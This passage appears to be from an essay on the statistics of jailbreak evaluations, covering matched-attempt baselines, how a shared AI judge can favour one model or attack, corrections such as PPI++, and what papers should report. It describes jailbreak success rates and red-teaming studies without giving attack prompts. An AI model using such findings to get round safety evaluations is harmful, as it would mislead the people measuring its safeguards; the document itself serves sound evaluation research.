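Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, even with perfect records. They found a similar mismatch in a jailbreak study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

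Evaluators should therefore compare an attack with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of requests to one model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, and found at least one success for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent benefit may have come from repeated attempts.

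Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. At first, one attack had a single attempt per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the other had up to 25 and succeeded on 64%. When both had up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The second attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

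The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate must measure what it is supposed to. The requests must be ones that a model should refuse, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as harmful. Only one would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Even a judge that recognised compliance perfectly would have counted helpful answers to the two acceptable requests as safety failures.

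### A shared judge can still favour one side

Using the same judge for every model removes the differences between judges, but the judge's errors cancel only if they are equally common for every model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success rate, 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These error rates would produce that result:

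| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge more readily labels System B's responses successful, which raises its recall on them but adds false positives. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference.

A shared judge can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses for compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judges may also favour responses from their own model family or make different mistakes on longer responses. Some attacks produce garbled or invented answers that judges wrongly count as harmful, so a shared judge can also favour one attack over another.

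The choice of judge can determine which model appears easier to jailbreak. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger difference when they tested eight attacks on three older models. The search for refusal phrases gave one attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

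The Qwen3 judge was not always stricter than the other methods. For a different attack, it reported a success rate of 37.3%, while the trained classifier reported zero. Without human labels for those responses, there is no way to tell which rate was more accurate.

Small differences in error rates matter most when the true rates are low. Timm and colleagues' judge had a false positive rate of 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on every other model in the sample. Suppose 2% of attempts on Gemini and 3% of attempts on Grok 4.3 truly succeeded. With the published miss rates, the measured success rates would be about 6% for Gemini and at most 5% for Grok, which reverses their order. The difference in false positive rates comes from only a few responses and could be due to chance, but a comparison this close should not depend on that difference.

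However, errors of that size could not explain the Leaderboard's largest gap. A random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For errors to explain this gap, the judge would have to miss far more successes on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than it did on the models in the labelled sample.

Maple and colleagues try to reduce the problem by dividing each system's violation rate by that of a reference system and grading the ratio. They say this absorbs part of the error common to both systems, but acknowledge that errors may not cancel evenly. Division does not remove false positives, even if the judge's error rates are identical for both systems. Suppose the true violation rates are 5% for the reference and 20% for another system. The ratio is 4, which earns the lowest grade, "Poor". With the error rates from MLCommons' labelled sample,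 the measured rates would be 40% and 47%, so the ratio would fall to 1.2 and the grade would rise to "Good". The effect on the actual benchmark should be smaller, since its false positive rate must be lower. With a false positive rate of 10%, the ratio would be 1.8 and the grade "Fair".

### Correcting two models at once

An evaluator might hope to label one set of responses, calculate the judge's error rates, and use them to correct every model's score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. He had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers, which made it possible to check the corrected scores:

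| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its confidence interval did not reveal the error. When both models share the same error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by Youden's J, which can enlarge the gap but cannot change its direction unless the judge is worse than chance. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. For Gemma's answers J was only 0.09, so the judge did little better than chance, and correcting each model separately gave a result too uncertain to be useful.

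Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses and find that 12% are successful. The judge flags 15% of the same 200, but only 13% of all 2,000 responses. The sample probably contained a slightly higher share of successes than the full set, so the estimate falls to 11% when λ is 0.5. The method sets λ according to how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate.

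On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a confidence interval of 6 to 24 points that excluded the true lead of 4.8. PPI++ also needs a labelled sample from each model, and avoiding that is the main advantage of shared error rates. Fiedler tested question answering, not jailbreaks, but the shared correction uses the same arithmetic for both.

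### Errors in the reference labels

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. At best they recover the rate the labellers would have reported if they had read every response. If the labellers are wrong, the corrected rate is wrong too, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without fixing that error.

The same formula applies to labellers' mistakes. Suppose that 20% of responses contain working malicious code, and that experts recognise 90% of these but wrongly count 5% of the rest. They would report 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 22%. Perfectly correcting an AI judge's results to match the experts' labels would also give 22%.

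Timm and colleagues rechecked disputed labels, and their results show how much label errors can affect a corrected success rate. If the judge reported a success rate of 20%, correcting it with the error rates measured before the recheck would give 25%, while using those measured afterward would give 24%. The change is small, but they rechecked only the disputed labels.

Mistakes that people and the judge share are harder to detect. Both might count a program as a success because it looks convincing, even though it does not run. The judge would then seem more accurate than it is, and the correction would leave those false successes in the total. Running a sample of the programs can expose some of these errors.

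Medical researchers can estimate how common a disease is without a perfect reference test, and Kantchelian and colleagues used a similar statistical model for antivirus engines. Such methods often assume that labellers make mistakes independently, which may well be false for people working from the same instructions. Statistics also cannot settle a disagreement about whether broken code counts as a success.

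### What the researchers ask papers to report

Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Fiedler make overlapping requests. Between them, they want papers to state:

- what counts as a success, and whether the percentage refers to responses or to requests with at least one success
- how many attempts each request received, when the attempts stopped, and how the evaluator chose the response to score
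- how often the unchanged requests succeeded with the same number of attempts
- the judge's version, instructions and score threshold, and whether the attack also used that judge
- the judge's recall and false positive rate, with confidence intervals, separately for each model and attack where errors may differ
- whether the published rate is raw or corrected, and whether the correction used the same error rates for every model
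- who labelled the reference sample, whether they knew which model or attack they were looking at, and how they resolved disagreements.

Fiedler adds that when the judge performs poorly or unevenly, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

Estimating a separate error rate for each combination of model and attack is the most expensive item on the list. The previous section estimated that each combination needs about 140 labelled successes, so eight attacks on three models would require 3,360, and some combinations may never produce 140. An evaluator with less money could label a smaller sample from every model and attack, publish the counts, and avoid ranking models whose rates are close.

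Keeping every response and verdict takes much less work. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the data saved from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse. With complete records, another researcher can apply a better judge or a different definition of success without repeating the attacks.
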